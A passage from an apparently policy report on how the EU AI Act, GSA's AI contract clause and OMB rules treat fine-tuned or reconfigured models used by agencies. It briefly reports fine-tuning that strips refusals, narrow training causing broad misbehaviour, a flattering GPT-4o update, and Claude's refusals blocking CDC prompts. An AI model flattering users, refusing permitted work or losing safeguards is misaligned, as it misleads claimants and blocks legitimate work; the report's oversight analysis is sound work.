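Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so a modifier becomes a provider by using about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights on 100 million tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of that threshold. One pass through the contractor's 5,000 past enquiries, at 500 tokens each, would take about $10^{18}$ FLOP, or one two-millionth of the threshold.

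Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so a contractor that trains all the weights reaches the threshold only if it uses at least a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For this model, that is 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion benefits enquiries.

Some developers do not publish how much compute they used. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this substitute threshold would be $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, about 63 times lower than the real one. Customers can therefore become providers with less compute when the developer does not disclose its figure, though the 100-million-token job would still use about 800 times less than the substitute threshold.

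A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the extra duties on testing, incidents and security.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a contractor would be unwise to ignore them.

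### Small changes and a high threshold

Hardly any of the worrying modifications in the experiments would take close to a third of the original model's training compute. The insecure-code experiment and Perplexity's retraining of R1 needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Compressing a model, writing a new system prompt or connecting a document library usually takes no training.

The Commission set the threshold so high partly because EU product law treats a modified product as new only if the change is important. A modification this large should change a model enough for authorities and other developers to need new documentation, and would probably use enough data to raise new copyright questions. The Commission also believes the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a change would affect systemic risk. It chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount to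 treat large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold and may revise the rule as people use more compute to modify models.

The best argument for this approach is that it limits the burden on small developers. Hugging Face hosts so many altered models that the AI Office could not usefully read a file on each. Compute is also a fair guide to how much new knowledge or skill a model could have gained. But very little training can change whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so compute is a poor guide to that.

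Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect on safety, because for most models crossing it means more documentation. The new provider must describe its testing, but does not have to test refusals in particular or reach a pass mark. The high threshold matters most for models with systemic risk, whose providers must carry out adversarial tests. A contractor could weaken such a model's refusals by training it on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and, under the one-third measure, have no duty to repeat those tests.

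The guidelines leave some room to close this gap because their underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, including in its systemic risk. The Commission could argue that someone who strips the safeguards from a dangerous model using little compute has changed its systemic risk. The Commission's public summary is less flexible. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute, and a contractor who relied on the summary would conclude that nothing more was required.

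The Commission's point about foresight also implies that developers can anticipate the effects of smaller changes. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supports this for skills such as hacking, but it doesn't show that developers can anticipate the errors an agency's modified model might make about savings limits.

A regulator would also have trouble checking the compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical mechanism in existing regulation for verifying the training compute that developers report, or for detecting fine-tuning and distillation that avoid a threshold. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error in estimates. This uncertainty hardly matters for a contractor 50,000 times below the threshold, but it could matter for a company close to it.

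### Who answers below the threshold

The contractor's fine-tuning may fall below the threshold but still make the developer's documentation wrong. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must then update it. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes someone else made.

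That provider may never hear of the changes, because the Act does not oblige the modifier to report them. Orrick advises developers to use contracts that require customers to report any fine-tuning promptly, allow audits, limit what they change, and compensate the developer if their breach leads to a fine. OpenAI or Anthropic could put such terms in a contract with a paying customer. A developer that publishes its weights has less freedom to set terms, because a licence that restricts use or modification too much can lose the Act's open-source exemption. The Commission permits proportionate safety terms, but as Meta found with ChatBIT, a developer can enforce a licence only against people it knows about.

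There may be an exception for anyone who releases a modified model under their own name or trademark. Orrick thinks they may become the provider however little compute they used. On that reading, Perplexity could be the provider of R1 1776 in Europe, and Microsoft could be the provider of MAI-DS-R1. The benefits contractor might not be a provider, because it never releases its model separately.

The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications are counted together. If they are, a company that spends 10% of the original compute on retraining each year would pass the one-third threshold in the fourth year. Orrick suggests keeping a running total. It is also uncertain who is responsible when a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The Commission will decide case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

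### A test that includes the consequences

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, a December 2025 paper by law professor Hacker and operations management professor Holweg, proposes a different rule. It would keep a compute threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", a structured look at whether the modification creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. Duties would grow with the extent of the change and with the likelihood and severity of the harm.

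They borrow a method from engineering called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product could fail and considers how severe, frequent and hard to detect each failure would be. Engineers commonly score each of these from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. For the benefits assistant, wrongly telling people that they don't qualify might score 8 for severity, 4 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 288. A rude tone might score 2, 7 and 2, which gives 28. The contractor would work on the eligibility answers first, and the amount of compute used would not affect the score.

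Hacker and Holweg also consider changes made without fine-tuning. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated manuals and puts workers in danger. In another, a chatbot that assesses car insurance eligibility reproduces discrimination in the company's past data.

Consequence scanning can only catch consequences that people think of. Nobody who fine-tuned a model on insecure code before 2025 would have listed bad marriage advice among the risks. The contractor also has a financial interest in finding that its change is harmless. It would help if, as Hacker and Holweg propose, the original developer tested the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier tested its own version in the setting where people will use it. They also propose a database of models and modifications, which would let the original developer learn what changes others had made.

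Keeping a copy of the base model would let investigators ask both versions the same question. If only the modified one gives a harmful answer, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modifier. That is a sensible starting point, but it could be too generous to developers. If harmless fine-tuning removes refusals because they depended only on the first few words of the model's response, part of the fault lies in the original training.

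### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The rules on high-risk systems have no compute threshold. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on changed purposes explicitly covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

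A benefits agency could meet this condition without changing the software. It might buy an AI assistant for drafting letters, then instruct its officials to paste in case files and ask whether each person qualifies. The officials would then be using the assistant to help decide who receives a benefit, so the agency would have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

It is less clear what happens if one official starts doing this unprompted. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider wrote in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, and one person's habit doesn't change those. The agency also might not notice the habit.

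Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt from high-risk status, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting letters by subject, or only prepare for a human assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and a system that judges personal circumstances may well do so. A provider that relies on the exception must record its reasoning and register the system. Since July 2026, the public register no longer has to include a summary of that reasoning, but authorities can still ask to see the full assessment.

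A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. For example, an agency might buy an eligibility system that meets the Act's requirements and fine-tune it on its own past decisions. If the vendor had not planned for this and the system became less accurate than the Act requires, the agency would become its provider, even if the training took only a few hours. Adding a new document library or switching the underlying model could have the same effect. This test fits the experimental evidence much better than the one-third rule, but someone has to re-evaluate the system to know whether it still complies.

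An agency in this position needs information from the original supplier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires that supplier to provide adequate technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

The duty has a large exception for suppliers that have clearly specified that customers must not turn their systems into high-risk ones. One sentence in the terms of sale could be enough, and a cautious company has good reason to include it. If the agency still used the system for eligibility decisions, it would become the provider but have no legal right to the supplier's help.

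A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and technical access with whoever supplies the model inside it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. DeepSeek is unlikely to negotiate with every contractor that downloads its weights, and the amendment does not make clear whether a standard licence would be enough. Both suppliers and new providers can be fined for breaking these rules.

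### What a public deployer must do

An agency that uses someone else's high-risk system unchanged still has duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

The agency must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would rule out a nominal check by a junior official who is not allowed to overturn a recommendation. But the Act sets no minimum time per case. An official who reviews 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each, about enough to read a summary but not a case file. A more general duty to train staff in AI became weaker in 2026. Organisations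 must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the public body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the public body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The public body sends the results to the national authority and updates the assessment when these facts change. Under the 2026 amendments, it can refer to relevant parts of an existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire to help.

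An assessment of this kind would have required New York's officials to describe what might happen to a tenant if the chatbot misinformed a landlord. It would not necessarily have required them to test the chatbot with questions about housing vouchers, because the assessment calls for descriptions and plans, not measured error rates. The amendments make it easier to test for bias by allowing, but not requiring, deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct it, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

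Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered. The agency's entry includes a summary of its rights assessment, which gives outsiders more to examine than New York's list of tools did. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.

### Delayed duties and early enforcement

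Most of these protections do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to public services, is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement covers human oversight, rights assessments and the supplier's duty to cooperate. It does not explicitly cover the article on registration, but that article depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it can have little effect before then.

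Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the 2030 deadline as covering any type of AI system for public authorities, but the regulation limits it to high-risk ones. An agency that launches an eligibility system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could have two years and eight months longer to comply than one that launches a month later. The exemption gives agencies a reason to hurry a launch and then put off improvements that might count as a significant change.

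Enforcement against model developers is further ahead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. A contractor that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the developer's documentation is inadequate.

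National authorities, which will supervise most agencies and contractors, are less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

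Claimants who use the benefits assistant already have one protection, because since August 2026 chatbots have had to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system. But until December 2027 the agency can use a cheaply fine-tuned model to assess claims without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties. In the meantime, claimants have to rely on data-protection law and their ordinary rights to challenge an official decision.

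## United States rules for buying and using AI in federal agencies

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. If the benefits agency were federal, three arrangements would cover different parts of its assistant. Government scientists test some models before release, with the developers' agreement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, sets terms for companies that sell AI to the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets rules for how agencies use AI.

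### Review of models before release

CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek's models, also tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, sometimes before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements with the centre's predecessor in August 2024. The centre mainly tests for national security risks, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. The benefits agency could learn little from a good result about how well the model handles savings limits, and nothing about a version that its contractor fine-tunes six months later.

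Companies made further voluntary commitments to President Trump on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. An auditor at OpenAI could check how carefully the company tests its models, but the commitments don't provide for an audit of the benefits contractor, which is not one of the six companies.

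### What the purchasing clause covers

GSA's rules for sellers are in a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to, so an agency that bought its AI assistant in 2025 may have none of the protections described below.

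The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A large language model must be a material feature of the product and must handle government data, which includes the model's answers as well as the material an agency supplies. The clause would cover the benefits assistant but not a contractor's own back-office use of a chatbot, unless the government has access to that chatbot or the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also would not cover an assistant that the agency's own staff built from a downloaded open-weight model, because no company would have sold it to the agency.

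Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service and company policies. It also requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The word "configure" is useful here because the benefits contractor controls the document library and standing instructions even when it has no access to the weights. A contractor that told the model to answer confidently whenever the search found nothing would have trouble showing reasonable efforts.

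Contractors must also give the agency a summary of the steps a system records while producing an answer, including the sources it retrieved. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) quotes the clause's warning that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An official could still use the summary to find that a wrong answer about savings came from last year's guidance. Nobody outside New York's project could trace the MyCity chatbot's wrong answers in this way. If the system cannot produce such a summary when the contract begins, the contractor may supply an interim substitute while it tries to add that capability.

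### Changes from the March and June drafts

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on March 6, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The draft would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

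The law firm Baker Botts described the draft as prohibiting vendors from maintaining safety restrictions. That is slightly too broad, because GSA had added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Vendors could have kept refusals trained into the weights but might have had to remove an external filter that blocked the same requests. That would have been a poor distinction, because contractors can inspect and adjust a filter, and fine-tuning doesn't erode it as it erodes trained refusals.

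In June GSA pulled back the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new draft also gave contractors written notice and time to fix a fault before the government could end a contract for cause. GSA took comments until August 3 and made more changes in the final version.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
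|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems of all kinds | Large language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other companies bound | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four roles, including model developers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
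| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Some exceptions for open-source AI, but not for models that publish only their weights |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow its "unbiased AI principles". The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma" that a system must not favour. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of this language with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and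 concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that contractors may still have to hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles.

Some of the political risk remains. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means. An official could use it to reject a supplier for political reasons. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, saw the same danger in the objectivity requirement, but thought the shorter final version left less room for abuse than the drafts.

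### Notice of harmful changes

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that noticeably increases bias in the system's output, weakens its safeguards, or makes its answers less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the contractor found.

The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem, which could be long after the change. Suppose the contractor installs a new version of the model on March 1, and the new version gives a harmful answer to 1 question in 500. The contractor discovers this on May 1 and notifies the agency on May 8, as the clause allows. The assistant answers 40,000 questions a month, so by May 8 it has given about 180 harmful answers.

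Contractors may have no faults to report if they never look for them, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without giving them any reason to look. The requirement to describe an evaluation encourages contractors to run one, but only once they suspect that something has changed.

It is also unclear how large a change must be to count as material. Suppose an update raises the assistant's failure rate on eligibility questions from 3% to 4%. If 60% of the 40,000 monthly questions concern eligibility, that adds 240 wrong answers a month, but a contractor might decide in good faith that the change is not material. The agency could avoid this dispute by setting a numerical threshold in its order.

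Under a separate rule, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions of a model side by side before withdrawing the old one. The agency gets at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This is long enough to run several thousand test questions if the agency has already written them and knows the right answers. An agency that starts when the notice arrives could spend most of a 15-day period writing the questions.

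The contractor often can't control when a model is retired, because the developer or cloud host decides. In that case, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice it receives and must make its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it can. Zava gives a recent commercial example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. A contractor that used all five business days would have told the agency by October 7, leaving 54 days. After a 30-day test, the agency would have had 24 days to fix any problems it found.

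A release labeled "minor" because of its size can still have a large effect on the people who use it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it made the model too flattering and agreeable, though the update had not changed the model's name. An agency with 15 days to examine an update like that would need to test more than whether the model answers benefits questions accurately.

### The right to test and to suspend

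The government may run its own automated tests on a system, and contractors must make their best efforts to provide the tools. Under the March draft, the tests could cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and Zava describes the same right in the final version. This is the most valuable part of the clause for the benefits agency because officials can test the assistant with the contractor's fine-tuning, instructions and documents in place, instead of relying on the developer's results for the original model.

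Agencies can also choose what to test, because the clause covers bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors the government selects. An agency could therefore ask a model the same 600 questions about the agency's rules each month and compare its replies with answers written by caseworkers. It could add ordinary enquiries to check for unnecessary refusals, and questions on other subjects to check for the broader damage that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

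The March draft treated these tests as government data and let officials keep the questions secret. Secrecy stops a contractor from training its model on the answers, which would inflate the score and make the test useless. But an engineer told only that the assistant failed on savings limits will struggle to find out whether the search or the model caused the failure. The agency could keep most of its questions secret and release a few that the assistant failed, then replace those with new ones.

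A right to test does not require anyone to test. New York could have tested its chatbot before launch without a special clause, because it was the customer and had the finished product. Testing takes staff who know the rules, and GSA's clause does not provide those staff.

If a test goes badly, the government can suspend the system at any time. The drafts allowed suspension until the supplier fixed the problem, so the final version gives officials more freedom. Suspending the benefits assistant would stop new wrong answers within minutes, but it would send 40,000 questions a month to the telephone lines. An agency without staff to answer them might leave a faulty assistant running. Suspension would not help claimants who have already acted on bad advice, and the agency would need the assistant's records to find them.

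Those records and the model itself may disappear when the contract ends. Contractors must then delete government data and any custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, since a model may reproduce parts of the letters it was trained on. But if a claimant appeals a year later, an investigator could no longer put the same question to the same version of the model. An agency that uses a model in its decisions should choose what to keep before the contractor deletes anything.

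### Subcontractors and open-weight models

The June draft would have imposed duties on developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that some of these companies might have no part in the main contract. The software industry group BSA complained that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to the companies that develop their models. A small firm that builds a benefits assistant is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Google to rewrite its terms.

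Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that approach. Contractors must now pass the clause on to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, must use its best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

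This is a sensible way to protect data, but it is less suited to tracking changes in a model's behaviour. In a government cloud, the developer usually never handles the agency's data, such as claimants' files. It may therefore have no duties under the clause, including any duty to warn the agency, even though it trains each new version. The host and the contractor would have to learn about a weakened safeguard from the developer's public documents, from a separate agreement, or by testing.

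The difficulty is plainer with open-weight models, because a contractor that downloads gpt-oss has no purchase contract with OpenAI in which to add new duties. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the June draft's demands on open-weight developers unworkable, and it was right that a contractor cannot impose terms on a company it never deals with. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

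GSA responded by distinguishing "fully open" models, which have published architecture, weights, code and training data, from "open-weight" models, which have published weights but not the corresponding training code and data. Contractors do not have to pass on the rules about foreign control for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. Most well-known downloadable models, including Llama, gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1, have published weights but not their full training data.

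One reasonable argument for this distinction is that outsiders can search published training data for political slant or planted triggers, whereas weights alone are much harder to interpret. But few agencies could search trillions of tokens. In Perplexity's R1 1776, censorship returned after the American company compressed its own retrained version. Only a test of the compressed model could have caught this fault, and a check on where the model came from would have missed it.

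### OMB's rules for agencies

OMB's main rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum that applies whether agencies buy or build a system. It excludes national security systems, so it would not cover Claude on classified military networks. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to plan for performance monitoring in their contracts and limits suppliers' use of non-public government data to train commercial models. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, on the unbiased AI principles.

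The strictest requirements in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can be high-impact even when an official makes the final decision. OMB presumes some uses are high-impact, including ruling on applications for important federal benefits and detecting fraud in them.

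An agency with a high-impact system must do the following:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world
- complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and the plans for reassessing it, with a review by someone who did not build it
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
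- train the people who operate it, and make sure that humans can oversee it and intervene
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- seek comments from users and the public

An agency that cannot access the model or its code must still test it, either by sending questions and examining the answers or by giving the supplier test data to run. The benefits agency, for example, doesn't need the weights to find out whether the assistant gets savings limits wrong.

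An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. Both exceptions have legitimate uses, but a trial label can last a long time, as it did for New York's chatbot, which was labeled "beta" for more than two years. A pilot that keeps expanding could affect thousands of claimants before anyone applies the full rules.

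The assistant that tells claimants which form to send would probably not be high-impact, because it doesn't decide anything. This leaves a substantial gap, because if the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply and would have no decision to appeal. The same assistant would probably be high-impact if officials used it to judge applications, although an agency could argue that its output was only one factor. That argument would be weak if the officials had two minutes per case and nearly always agreed with the assistant.

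### Whether a change requires a new test

Neither GSA's clause nor M-25-21 has a simple rule that an agency must retest a system whenever it changes the weights or configuration. The closest requirement is that agencies' monitoring of high-impact AI must be designed to detect changes to a system after deployment, and changes in its context or data. Fine-tuning and new instructions are changes of this kind, so an agency that ignored them would struggle to show that its monitoring was adequate. But an agency could comply by watching for problems after the change instead of testing before it.

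The OMB rules that M-25-21 replaced were clearer. M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024, required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification to the AI or its context of use. The review had to include new tests of the system's performance in real-world conditions. This requirement would have covered an agency that fine-tuned a high-impact model on its own past decisions, as long as the agency recognised the change as significant.

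| Change to the benefits assistant | Under GSA's clause | Under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor fine-tunes it again | The contractor must report any material worsening it identifies; the agency may test | Monitoring should detect the change if the use is high-impact |
| The agency's own staff fine-tune it | The agency may test but does not have to | Monitoring should detect the change if the use is high-impact |
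| An official rewrites the standing instructions | The agency may test but does not have to | Monitoring should detect the change if the use is high-impact |
| Officials begin using it to decide claims | The agency may test but does not have to | The new use is probably high-impact, so testing and an impact assessment must come first |

Extending the assistant to eligibility decisions is therefore the change most likely to require a new test. It is also the easiest to miss, because the software doesn't change. The requirement helps only if someone notices that officials are using the assistant this way and recognises it as a new use.

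Rewriting the instructions is easier to detect but may have no consequences under either set of rules. Suppose an official wants the assistant to sound friendlier, so she deletes the line that forbids it to tell anyone that a claim will succeed. The assistant may then tell claimants that theirs will, and some may spend money they never receive. The contractor made no change, so it has none to report. It must provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the customer configures the model, but the official might not read them first. If the assistant only gives information, M-25-21's testing requirements probably don't apply either.

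### How far agencies have complied

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after M-25-21 appeared, to document that their high-impact systems met the requirements. They are supposed to stop using any system that does not, unless they have a waiver. They also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses.

The task had grown quickly even before that deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Their uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. These figures cover only uses, so they don't show how many agencies had checked their systems properly. An agency may also list more uses than another because it counted them more carefully.

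In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools it had approved for use with patient information. The officials who approved the tools had not coordinated with the VA's patient safety centre. Clinicians could use these general-purpose tools to help with medical notes and decisions, where an omitted allergy or diagnosis could harm a patient.

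## What oversight of government AI should cover

The table below compares the main cases by what changed after the original developer had tested its model.

| Case | What changed | What happened to the risk | Who could see it | Test that would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on everyday instructions | Weights | Rose: they answered more harmful requests | Whoever tested them again | The same harmful requests before and after training |
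| LLaMA, trained with safety examples | Weights | Fell for harmful requests, but the model became overcautious about harmless ones | Whoever tested it again | Harmful requests, plus harmless ones that sound alarming |
| GPT-4o, trained on insecure code | Weights | Rose on subjects unrelated to code | The researchers | Questions on other subjects, in the format of the training data |
| gpt-oss, retrained by OpenAI before release | Weights | Rose in biology, hardly at all in hacking | OpenAI and, in part, METR | Hostile fine-tuning followed by capability tests |
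| DeepSeek R1, retrained by Microsoft | Weights | Fell for censorship and for harmful output | Anyone who downloaded it | Questions on blocked topics, plus harmful requests |
| DeepSeek R1, retrained and then compressed by Perplexity | Weights, twice | Censorship fell, then returned | Perplexity and its customers | Sensitive questions put to the compressed version |
| Llama, adapted for the Chinese and US militaries | Weights and use | Unknown | The makers and perhaps their military users | Military tasks marked by specialists |
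| New York's chatbot for business owners | Configuration and use, later also weights | Rose: it gave unlawful advice | The city, its contractors and anyone who asked | Officials' questions, each asked several times |
| The VA's contract script | Configuration and use | Rose: it marked contracts that hospitals needed | The VA and DOGE, until reporters obtained the code | 100 contracts that staff knew well |
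| Claude at the CDC | Use | Refusals blocked some of the agency's prompts | CDC staff, then Anthropic | The agency's own prompts |
| Claude Gov on military networks | Use, and weights with each new version | Unknown | The Defense Department and its contractors | Realistic military requests, with a cleared outsider reading the results |

### Measured effects and documented harm

Researchers who fine-tuned Llama 2 measured how often it gave harmful answers before and after training, so they could attribute the increase to it, but no claimant or patient was relying on the model. New York's chatbot and the VA's script were in real use, but reporters did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong and could not show that the script had caused any cancellations.

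Neither of those two government failures involved fine-tuning, as far as anyone knows. A rule that covered only fine-tuned models would have missed both.

Williams and colleagues want governments to pay more attention to modified models, but they concede that verifiable examples of downstream developers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists tend to report how someone misused a system without asking whether anyone had modified its model. Their closest example is image generators, which people have modified to make more realistic deepfakes, but they do not know whether the deepfakes in the news came from modified models.

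Such harm may also be rare. Without records of which version of a model gave which answer, nobody can tell whether it is rare or hard to trace. That uncertainty is a reason to start with inexpensive measures, such as keeping records, before imposing heavy requirements on thousands of companies.

### Where the duties should fall

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. The first puts duties on upstream developers, which generally have the money and expertise to meet them. Many already monitor their customers, limit fine-tuning and leave a margin in their safety assessments for later improvements, so a law could make common practice universal. But a regulator with power only over the original developer could not act against a contractor that made a model dangerous. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid it to do itself. A cautious developer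 might ban useful modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it monitored them. Many of these duties would also be impractical once a model's weights have been downloaded.

Duties on downstream developers would let a regulator deal directly with whoever made the change. Well-meaning contractors would also know what to check. But the number of companies makes this difficult. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms might leave the market because of the cost, or ignore the rules because they expect no inspection. Some could not comply because they lack the access needed to find the damage they have done.

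The third approach relies on voluntary guidance and on liability law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. Governments can issue guidance without passing a law, and courts may later use that guidance to decide what counted as reasonable care. Liability can also cover harms that rule-makers did not anticipate. But someone suing over wrong advice would have to prove that a developer or contractor had been careless and that this had caused the loss, and the defendant would hold most of the evidence.

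Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, placing duties on upstream developers as governments regulate them, and monitoring closely before placing any duties on downstream developers. The downstream rule they sketch for later would cover only modified versions of models that the law already regulates. It would apply to someone who had knowingly weakened a model's safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe the risk might have become unacceptable. That person would have to register the model and show that the risk was acceptable, for example by showing that the original developer's safety case still held.

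A contractor that trains a model on 5,000 harmless enquiries could escape this rule, because it would not know that the training had weakened the model's refusals. A government can avoid much of this dilemma in its own use of AI by telling its departments to test what they buy or build, without regulating every start-up that modifies a model.

### How a weak rule can reduce care

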